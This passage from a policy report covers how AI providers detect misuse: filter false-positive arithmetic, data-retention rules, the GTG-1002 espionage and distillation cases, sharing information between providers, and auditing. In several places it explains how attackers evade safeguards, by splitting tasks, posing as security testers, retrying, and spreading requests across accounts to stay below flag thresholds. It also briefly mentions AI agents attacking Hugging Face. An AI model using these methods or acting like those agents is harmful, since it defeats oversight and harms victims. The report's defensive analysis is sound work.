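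The result depends heavily on how often the two checks make the same mistakes. If both tend to flag security testers, the second might keep 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, which would leave 20,000. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agree less often than two separate classifiers do, which is one reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on the number of harmful requests, which nobody knows. If there were 10,000 a day instead of 100, the same two checks would produce about 10,000 flags, and 90% of them would be correct. A provider that reports only how many requests it blocked hasn't shown whether its filter works.

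Providers also block far more requests than people could review. At Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate, a provider that received 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them. If only 100 of the requests were harmful, nearly all the refusals would be mistakes.

An attacker can also try again. If the two checks together catch 90% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes seven attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one through. The provider can notice the failed attempts only if it keeps a record of them, which some customers' contracts forbid.

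### Do filters hurt defenders more than attackers?

Filters block more honest people than criminals. Critics argue that this also leaves defenders worse off, because criminals can use unfiltered models.

One example comes from 72news, a Russian site that summarised an Axios report in October. Attackers broke into OpenCode, an open-source platform, and obtained its keys to services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Dax Raad, one of its creators, said the attack lasted two days without a break. Leading models helped his team at first, then refused once the team uploaded code that might be malicious. The team could continue only after getting access to a less restricted OpenAI programme.

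Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) makes the same complaint for Cisco's security research group, Talos, arguing that restrictive models slow down teams responding to attacks as they happen. A software developer describes a smaller case in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's coding tool found a flaw in his product that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. To apply for an exemption from the safeguards, he would have had to wait several business days, show an ID, and give up any exemption from data retention.

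Defenders can also do a lot of good with these models. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* reports that AI tools found a serious flaw in October in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and another in Java less than a month later. It argues that because attackers already have public, open-source AI tools, defenders need better ones.

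The best reply is that defenders probably wouldn't get the strongest models unfiltered anyway. The essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that users who are sent to the weaker Opus 5% of the time would otherwise, in practice, have had Opus all the time. Anthropic likewise says that a narrower biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. This argument is persuasive if the provider would have held the model back, which outsiders can't check.

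The 5% comes from Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 falls back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026), that figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that false positives disrupt. It also isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, which counts individual requests. If a session has 20 requests and the filter flags one request in 400, about 5% of sessions will include a flag. Rates also differ widely between users, so a novelist may never see a block while a security engineer might see one every hour.

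Over-blocking has also fallen since June. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer security-related blocks per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce them. Its business customers can also use Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests fixes, and runs on the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

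Neither side has measured how much filters slow down attackers compared with defenders. Still, the critics seem right about abilities that attackers can get elsewhere. Blocking those slows defenders down and barely affects a criminal who can download another model. A filter is most useful for abilities that no downloadable model has yet, so the provider should review which abilities it blocks whenever a strong open-weight model comes out.

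They are also right about speed, since an exemption that takes several business days would have come too late for an attack that lasted two days. Security teams need approval before an attack starts, and a provider that blocks them needs staff who can lift the block at any hour.

### What an international rule would have to fix

So far, each provider decides what to filter and how well. A rule for several countries could build on what providers already do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, and found that companies already have the basic technology for fifteen. That finding assumes that the provider cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The rule could therefore bind companies that sell access, but it couldn't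 stop a government from switching off the filter on its own copy.

Countries would first have to agree on categories and define them in more detail than treaties usually do. Even if two countries both prohibited "help with cyberattacks", one might permit Irena's question about her login code and the other might block it. The agreement would need examples of what is permitted and what is prohibited, as a classifier's constitution has, and a way to update them within weeks.

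Access regimes also shouldn't simply adopt a provider's list of what to filter. At launch, Fable 5's new classifiers covered distillation and the development of leading AI models, as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up rival developers who may have weaker safeguards. Governments that want their own companies to catch up will see this as protecting Anthropic's lead.

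A minimum catch rate means little on its own because a filter could meet it by blocking everything. The rule would also need a maximum false-positive rate, measured separately for ordinary users and for people in fields such as security and medicine. Neither measurement needs an enormous test. If a filter catches all of 59 randomly chosen harmful requests of one kind, testers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of harmless requests, they would need to run about 3,000 of them without a single flag. Because real attackers adapt, the rule should also require a minimum number of hours of attack by skilled testers.

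The questions used to test a filter should be kept secret. A provider that has them can train its filter to pass, and attackers can practise on them if they are public. A list of detailed questions about weapons is also somewhat dangerous in itself. A government laboratory could keep the questions secret, but other countries might not trust its choices. One solution is for each country's laboratory to write its own set, test the filter through a secure connection, and share only the scores. The laboratories would have to replace questions regularly, because the provider sees each one during the test.

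The rule would also need separate settings for vetted customers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters, so a single required catch rate would either outlaw Mythos 5.1 or be too weak for Fable 5.1. For each vetted group, the rule could list the categories the provider may unblock and require a record of each account's setting.

### Customers whose contracts forbid logging

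Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy AI services under "zero data retention", a promise that the provider will delete each request and answer after processing it. The provider can still filter each exchange as it happens, but it can't search past exchanges for repeated attempts or for a harmful task spread over many requests.

Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models in June. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company or its cloud partner to keep requests and answers for 30 days. By default no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The company expected customers to dislike the change, and wrote in a risk report that it posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow (quoted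 in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

OpenAI took a different approach in August, when it announced Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer keeps the records, or OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and the customer holds the key. Software looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any alert. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that nobody outside the company could yet verify that the system finds patterns without staff reading the content, because OpenAI had not published the technical details.

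Two weeks later, Anthropic announced something similar. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers will be able to store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will search the records for signs of misuse and send alerts to the customer, whose staff will investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, so for them Anthropic has temporarily given up a safeguard it had called essential in August.

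Alerting the customer works well if a criminal has stolen an employee's password, because the customer also wants to stop the criminal. But if the customer is a front company for criminals, it learns from the alert to be more careful. Banks, by contrast, are not allowed to tell a customer that they have reported a suspicion.

An international rule could allow zero retention by the provider but require the customer to keep records for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, in storage where it can't alter them or delete them early. The provider would always receive the type, severity, time and account for each alert. After a serious alert, the customer would have to preserve the relevant records and let an authorised reviewer see them, or lose access to the model. A law firm could reasonably object to a foreign government's reviewer reading its clients' files, so the rule would have to let the customer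 choose from several approved reviewers, including some in its own country.

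## Detecting misuse across many requests and accounts

A filter that scores each exchange separately can miss a harmful project, because each step may be something honest people do every day. Someone breaking into a company's network needs to list the services on a server, test whether a password works and find out what a database contains. The company's own administrator asks a model for help with the same tasks.

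Fraud can be just as hard to detect in a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed how the studio made money from the deception.

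To catch such projects, a provider has to look at everything an account does over time and work out which accounts belong to the same person or company.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

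The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate instances of Claude, none of which had the wider context. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several a second, which is faster than a person can type or read. The accounts also sent Claude far more data than they got back as text. Investigators took this as a sign that the model was sorting stolen files, not explaining things to a human reader. They spent the next ten days mapping the operation and closing accounts as they found them, and they notified victims and the authorities.

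Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic gave no start date, so nobody else can tell how long the group had been active before the company noticed. It also published no internet addresses or file signatures. Other organisations could have searched for these in their own logs, and other analysts could have used them to test the attribution to China. Anthropic did publish such details for some of the cases it disclosed in September 2026.

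Claude's output was also unreliable evidence of what the group achieved. Some of the passwords it listed as obtained didn't work, and some of its supposed discoveries were public information. An investigator relying on the transcripts alone would have counted too many break-ins. Anthropic says it validated the handful of break-ins it reported, but doesn't explain how.

### The distillation campaigns disclosed in February 2026

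In the espionage case, individual accounts behaved strangely. In a distillation campaign, each account may look entirely normal.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A filter would have classed many of the requests as harmless. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and transparent reasoning. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

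| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says linked the accounts or identified the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

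Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as when it arrived and the address it came from. Anthropic didn't specify which metadata it used. It says it also compared internet addresses, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The developers mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

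Anthropic responded by building classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It tightened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which the proxies had exploited most, and shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The announcement doesn't give the number of accounts Anthropic closed.

Looking at one account at a time was not enough, as the averages show. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that the three campaigns lasted from weeks to months, so the first row of this table describes a level of use that many office workers could match. The other rows use figures that Anthropic published in September.

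| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three developers, as disclosed in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 over the whole period |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 56, or fewer than 6 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270, or 13 a day |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 in one day |

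A limit on each account's volume might have slowed Alibaba, but it would hardly have touched Moonshot.

### How far to trust the distillation figures

The effect of the campaigns is harder to establish than their existence. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He takes the Moonshot and MiniMax figures more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, they would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion used for one stage of training the open model Olmo 3. But he adds that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and that nobody knows how much use went undetected. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but that the company could not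 precisely quantify them.

The attribution rests almost entirely on evidence that only Anthropic and its partners have seen, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, pointed out that the disclosure came while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for stricter export controls on China. Anthropic also argued for such controls in the announcement. These are reasons to want an outside check, though they don't make the findings false.

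DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the accusations in February, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*. In September, after three US agencies made similar accusations, China's Commerce Ministry said the charges had no basis in evidence or law and that distillation was normal practice, including among American companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

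*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, supports Anthropic's broad account but contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This can't be right as written, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek may well have distilled GPT-5 later for something else.

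The totals also combine different activities. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed their customers' questions to Claude, shown those customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of the exchanges attributed to the two companies therefore began with real questions from customers who did not know they were using Claude.

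### Linking accounts, and who else looks suspicious

A common way to group accounts is to link any two that share a payment card, a device or an address. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, all three belong to one group, even though A and C share none of these.

Linking accounts by a shared detail can wrongly group thousands of strangers. A university, for example, may send all its students' traffic through a single internet address. A shared detail should therefore count for more when fewer accounts have it. A card that pays for 50 supposedly unrelated accounts is strong evidence that they are connected, while an address that 8,000 people use is almost no evidence.

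Behaviour adds further signals. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and volumes typical of a large company. Honest customers can show all of these signals:

| Signal | Honest customer who shows it |
|---|---|
| A new account that starts at its limit | A company moving an existing product to a new model |
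| Heavy use on a cheap subscription | A programmer who leaves coding agents running overnight |
| One prompt, repeated with small changes | An insurer sorting 40,000 claims |
| Requests that arrive in step | Scheduled jobs that start on the hour |
| A shared payment card | Ten employees whose manager pays |

Combining signals reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the signals were independent. If each of three independent signals appears in 1% of honest accounts, only one honest account in a million shows all three. But the insurer would show repetition, synchronised timing and a shared card together, because one automated system produces them all. Before acting on the combination, the provider needs to measure how often honest business customers show it.

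### Ten flags from one account, or half a flag from each of 100

For misuse that a filter does recognise, such as requests for exploits, the provider can count how often it flags each account.

Suppose an ordinary account makes 1,000 requests a month and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the rate in the earlier base-rate example. The account collects one flag a month on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it collects exactly *k* flags is approximately

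e^−1 ÷ k!

The chance of exactly ten flags is 0.368 ÷ 3,628,800, or about one in 10 million. The chance of ten or more is about one in 9 million. If a provider with 50 million such accounts reviewed every one with ten or more flags, it would wrongly pick out about six a month.

An attacker who uses one account is easy to find. If 50 of the account's 1,000 requests are harmful and the filter catches 95% of those 50, the account gets about 48 flags.

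If the attacker spreads the same 50 requests over 100 accounts, each account averages about half a flag from the harmful requests. If each also makes 1,000 harmless requests as cover, its average rises to about 1.5 flags, compared with 1 for an innocent account, and no sensible threshold separates the two.

Linking the accounts makes the misuse much easier to detect. The 100 accounts together would collect about 148 flags in a month, while 100 innocent accounts would average 100. If the provider sorted its 50 million accounts into 500,000 groups of 100, only about two innocent groups would reach 148 by chance. But the provider has to find the right 100 accounts first. If it links only 20 of them, those 20 would collect about 30 flags, while 20 innocent accounts would average 20, and thousands of innocent groups of that size would reach 30 by chance.

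False flags cluster on people whose honest work resembles misuse, such as security engineers and biologists, so the weakest assumption here is that they fall evenly on everyone. Suppose 100,000 of the 50 million accounts belong to such people and the filter wrongly flags 1% of their requests. These accounts average ten flags a month each, and a little over half of them reach the threshold. The provider then picks out about 54,000 innocent accounts instead of six, nearly all of them from this group.

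The provider can judge an account's flags more accurately by comparing the account with others that do similar work. Fifty flags would be unusual for an accountant but perhaps routine for a verified security tester. An attacker may therefore try to be classed as a security tester, so the provider should base the comparison on what it has verified, not on what the customer claims to do.

### Reviewing, suspending and waiting

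Once an account or cluster crosses the threshold, a person should review it before the provider does anything drastic. A case from May 2026 shows how much a reviewer can add. Anthropic's biology filter blocked requests for help with a grant application on altering the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever. If Anthropic had relied on the filter alone, the case would have ended there. But the application mentioned a military research institute, so investigators looked further and found a platform that gave covert access to Claude to dozens of researchers in places the company doesn't serve.

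The reviewers still could not establish what the research was for. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Klein said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus into a weapon. An institution's name is also weak evidence of its research's purpose. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

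Suspension is the usual next step. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, having found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. But a ban may delay a professional operation by only a few days. When the company closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The operator of the biology platform also returned within days.

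Anthropic tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can close the whole network at once. If a provider closes only 400 of 1,000 linked accounts, the operator knows to change the payment cards and addresses of the other 600. But waiting lets the misuse continue. In a distillation campaign, a week's delay lets the operator copy some more answers. In a break-in at a hospital, the same delay could do far more harm, so the provider should close each account as it finds it, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

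NSA, CISA and FBI recommend another response, which is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that they gain less from them. This avoids warning the operator, but it is dangerous when the suspicion is wrong, because an honest insurer would get worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal. Anthropic apologised in June for a hidden safeguard of roughly this kind. If providers use this method at all, they should limit it to clusters that a person has reviewed and record each case for an auditor.

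### What a misuse report should contain

If providers had to report every flag, the authorities would receive about 50 million mistaken reports a month from the 50 million accounts above, roughly ten times as many as the suspicious activity reports that American banks file in a year. The duty to report should therefore begin after human review and cover serious harm or coordinated evasion.

The report itself should let the reader judge the evidence without asking for the full conversations. Here is an invented example:

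| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspicion | Coordinated attempts to break into hospital networks |
| Accounts | 120, all opened between 3 and 9 March; four had passed an identity check |
| Links, strongest first | Six cards paid for 112 accounts; the other eight share only a range of internet addresses |
| Activity | 41,000 requests, of which the filter blocked 3,100; two examples attached |
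| What the users obtained | A list of exposed servers and one working exploit |
| Innocent explanation considered | A commissioned security test; both hospitals deny ordering one |
| Action | Provider closed all accounts on 12 March, warned the hospitals and preserved the records |

The entry on links protects account holders who may have nothing to do with the attack. Without it, an investigator would treat all 120 alike, although the evidence against eight of them is weak. The entry on what the users obtained shows how urgent the report is, because a working exploit needs a faster response than a blocked attempt.

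Different agencies need different reports. A cybersecurity agency can help the hospitals, the police can pursue the attackers, and an export-control agency such as BIS would want to know about a barred company operating through a front company. If a single national office received every report and forwarded it within hours, the provider would not have to choose which agency to tell. The office should also tell the provider whether the report was useful.

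Like a bank, an AI provider can keep a report secret from the customer, but it can hardly hide a suspension. It could give a general reason for the suspension, such as "linked to banned accounts", which is enough for an appeal but doesn't reveal which card or address exposed the link.

### Warning other providers

No single provider sees a whole campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the models DeepSeek distilled include ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to Lawfare, Google has described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. That is a small number, but five providers that each saw 100,000 similar queries would together have evidence of 500,000.

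According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House set out plans in April 2026 to share information on distillation with American AI companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers. It might still help providers recognise accounts that a competitor has banned, if the law lets them exchange enough information.

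American antitrust law is one obstacle. It forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a joint decision not to serve a particular customer can be an illegal boycott. The risk is greater with distillation because the customer is also a rival. If three American developers agreed to refuse all business from a new competitor, calling it a distiller would not necessarily protect them. The legal risk is lower if they share facts, such as the address of a proxy server, and each decides separately what to do. They should leave prices, sales and lists of ordinary customers out of what they share.

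The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging indicators of cyber threats, provided they first removed personal details unrelated to the threat. The exemption fits a case like GTG-1002 well but distillation less well, since someone who opens accounts and asks questions may be breaking the terms of service without attacking any computer. Congress set the law to expire in September 2025, so a provider has to check whether an extension covers the day it shares information.

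Privacy law restricts what a provider may pass on, and to whom. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents, with exceptions such as life-threatening emergencies. The act lets these companies share account records with other companies, but they generally may not volunteer them to the government. Whether the act covers conversations with an AI model is unsettled. In Europe, a provider needs a legal basis for sharing any personal data, including an email address or an IP address that identifies a user.

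Providers can compare some identifiers, such as card numbers, without handing over lists of customers. Suspects' card numbers could all be scrambled with the same formula, using a secret key held by a neutral clearing house that tells providers only which entries match. Without a key, anyone who knew the formula could recover the card numbers. At least the first six of a card number's 16 digits identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves at most a billion possibilities for each issuer. A computer can scramble all of these in seconds and see which ones match the scrambled entries.

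A match should prompt a review, never an automatic ban. Otherwise one provider's mistake could shut an innocent researcher out of every leading model at once, with no obvious place to appeal. The clearing house should therefore delete entries after a fixed period and pass on corrections as quickly as it passes on accusations.

### What a compute provider can notice

A company that rents out servers can record which addresses each machine contacts, when, and how much data it sends, all without reading its customers' work. If a rented server tries to log in to 60,000 different addresses in an hour, the operator has reason to suspect an attack. Complaints from the owners of those addresses are often the first sign of an attack.

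Much of this misuse involves very little computing power. Anthropic describes one criminal who used ten machines rented from Amazon to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords developers had left inside. Ten ordinary servers fall far below the thresholds in the chip rules. An operator could have noticed the huge downloads from app stores, though a company that studies app security might produce the same traffic.

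Cloud servers are also a convenient place to run proxy services. The cloud provider would see thousands of short connections arriving from users and a matching stream going out to an AI company, but it couldn't read the questions because the traffic is encrypted. A legitimate translation app produces much the same pattern, so the provider has reason to question the customer but not to disconnect them.

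Operators are least able to detect misuse when a customer runs an open-weight model on rented chips, because the traffic looks the same whether the model is answering homework questions or planning break-ins, and no model provider is watching the requests. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a smaller model given more computing time can match a larger one on some tasks. This kind of use may therefore become more common, since an attacker could do without the closed models whose providers watch for misuse.

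When an attacker uses a closed model through a rented server, the model provider and the cloud company each have part of the evidence. The model provider can read the requests but may know only the address of the proxy that sent them. The cloud company knows who rents the server at that address but can't see the requests. If the model provider shares the address and the times of the suspicious traffic, the cloud company can look up the customer and check whether the same payment card is used for other servers. In the biology case, Anthropic worked with partners to take down the relay servers.

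## Auditing providers and penalising failures

Nearly everything outsiders know about how well AI providers check their customers comes from the providers. Anthropic, for example, counted the accounts it banned, tested its filters and estimated its revenue from customers who broke its rules, all by itself. The figures may be right, but a government that grants or refuses access to a technology based on such checks has good reason to have them audited independently.

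An auditor has to establish that the checks exist, that the provider applies them to every customer they should cover, and that they work. TD Bank, for example, had monitoring software but excluded most of its payments from it. Cadence screened its customers' names, but its staff had given one customer a false name. An auditor who asked only whether these companies had a compliance programme might have passed both.

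### Scope and access

Halden, a hypothetical model provider, has a million business accounts and revenue of $2 billion a year. Its access regime requires it to refuse any company whose ultimate parent is in a barred country, and an auditor must check whether it complies.

The regulator and the auditor first agree which rules and what period the audit will cover, and include every route by which customers reach the model. An audit of Anthropic that left out sales through other companies' clouds would have missed 47% of its 2025 sales. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who propose outside audits of the leading AI developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an auditor who examines one component in isolation can draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company.

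The auditor then needs the customer files, the account logs and the alerts that staff closed without acting. The list of customers should come from Halden's billing records, not from its compliance department, because a customer who skipped the checks may have no compliance file but still gets a bill. The auditor should also interview staff, preferably without managers in the room, because staff may know things about a customer that aren't in the file.

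Halden will want to protect its secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If Halden forbids copying, the auditor can compute a short code from each file that would change if the file were altered. Halden keeps the file and the auditor keeps the code, so a regulator can later confirm that the file Halden produces is the one the auditor saw.

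### What 300 clean files prove

The auditor draws 300 accounts at random, traces each customer's ultimate parent from independent sources, and finds no errors. If 1% of Halden's files were wrong, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99^300 = 0.049). The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but among a million accounts that could still mean up to about 10,000 errors.

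A random sample is even worse at finding a small number of deliberate cheats. Suppose 50 of the million accounts belong to front companies for barred laboratories. The chance that the sample includes any of them is

1 − (1 − 50/1,000,000)^300 ≈ 1.5%

The auditor would have to draw about 58,000 files to have a 95% chance of including at least one front company. Checking them at an hour each and $600 a day would cost about $4.4 million. Even then, the auditor might not recognise the front company, because its owners would have prepared its papers carefully.

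A targeted sample does better if the auditor can guess where to look. Suppose recently formed companies opened 2,000 accounts in the past year that already spend heavily, and 40 of the 50 front companies are among them. Drawing 300 of those accounts would include at least one front company more than 99% of the time. The targeted sample wouldn't give an error rate for the other 998,000 accounts, so the auditor needs a random sample as well.

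### Test customers and test requests

With either sample, the auditor has to recognise a bad customer from the outside. To avoid this, the auditor can send Halden some customers whose true owners it already knows.

Over several months, the auditor has 60 test companies apply for accounts. Each hides an owner whom Halden should refuse, using a method found in real front companies: a holding company in another country, a friend who holds the shares, or a parent company that changes after approval. Halden accepts 12 of them. Its miss rate for customers of this kind is therefore about 20% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 32%), which the 300 clean files did not reveal.

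The auditor should also plant honest customers who look odd, such as a company whose director spells her name differently on two documents. Otherwise Halden could get a perfect score by refusing everyone with a foreign shareholder.

Test requests work in a similar way. The auditor uses an approved account to send requests that the filter should stop, and 20 linked accounts to send requests in a pattern that resembles distillation. The audit tests the filter and also checks whether an alert reached a person, how long that person took to open it, and whether Halden closed one account or all 20.

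Someone who submits false papers as a test may be committing fraud, so the regulator has to authorise planted tests in writing. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for auditors who follow established practice, and these would have to cover test customers explicitly. Using real companies whose owners have agreed to take part would be better still. One senior person at Halden should know that tests are under way, so that the company doesn't call the police, but not which accounts are involved. The auditor also has to change the disguises every year, or Halden will learn to catch the tests without getting better at catching front companies.

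### Findings, correction and publication

The auditor next has to explain the 12 acceptances. Suppose nine involved holding companies in one country whose share register Halden's software couldn't read, and the software treated an empty result as a pass.

Halden gets a draft of the findings and a short period to correct factual errors, but it has no say in the conclusions. It then has 60 days to repair the fault. It must also recheck every existing customer with a holding company in that country, since real front companies may have got in the same way. The auditor returns with new test companies, because resubmitting the old ones would show only that Halden had blocked those 12.

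The regulator and Halden's board should receive the full report. The public version can give the scope, the miss rate, the rate of wrongful refusals and the repair date, but leave out the country's name at least until the repair is complete.

Even a good audit report goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If Halden replaces its identity-checking contractor in March, the finding on identity checks should lapse then, even if the next full audit isn't due until December.

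### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The company would usually prefer an auditor who finds no problems, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment on pollution. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator.

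The system's rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from keeping a client for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

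The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to measure again at a random 20% of the readings. The researchers call these back-checks.
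- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also made back-checks at plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to seem suspicious.

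Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than better auditors, made the reports more accurate.

About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

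Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus itself had an effect. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers who made the back-checks might also have started taking bribes if it had continued.

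An access regime can copy most of this, with changes. There may be only a dozen or so large model providers in the world, and an auditor needs months to learn how one of them works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work, so a regulator might assign an auditor to a provider for three years. The regulator would pay the fee from a levy on all providers, and a different team would repeat a random fifth of the auditor's work.

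Repeating the auditor's work would be less useful here than it was in Gujarat, though. More than 40% of pollution readings there broke the limit, so a lenient auditor was bound to miss violations that a back-check would find. If 50 accounts in a million are bad, a careless auditor, a careful one and the team that checks them will all report a clean sample. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman that fits this case better. In his scheme, whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Gujarat could use back-checks instead because pollution varies by itself. Front companies are too rare for that, so the regulator should put a few of its own test accounts among the files the auditor is about to examine.

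The audited company can also help to pay in less obvious ways. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and analysed the incident with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but an investigator that needs so much help from the company it is investigating has a reason to avoid falling out with it.

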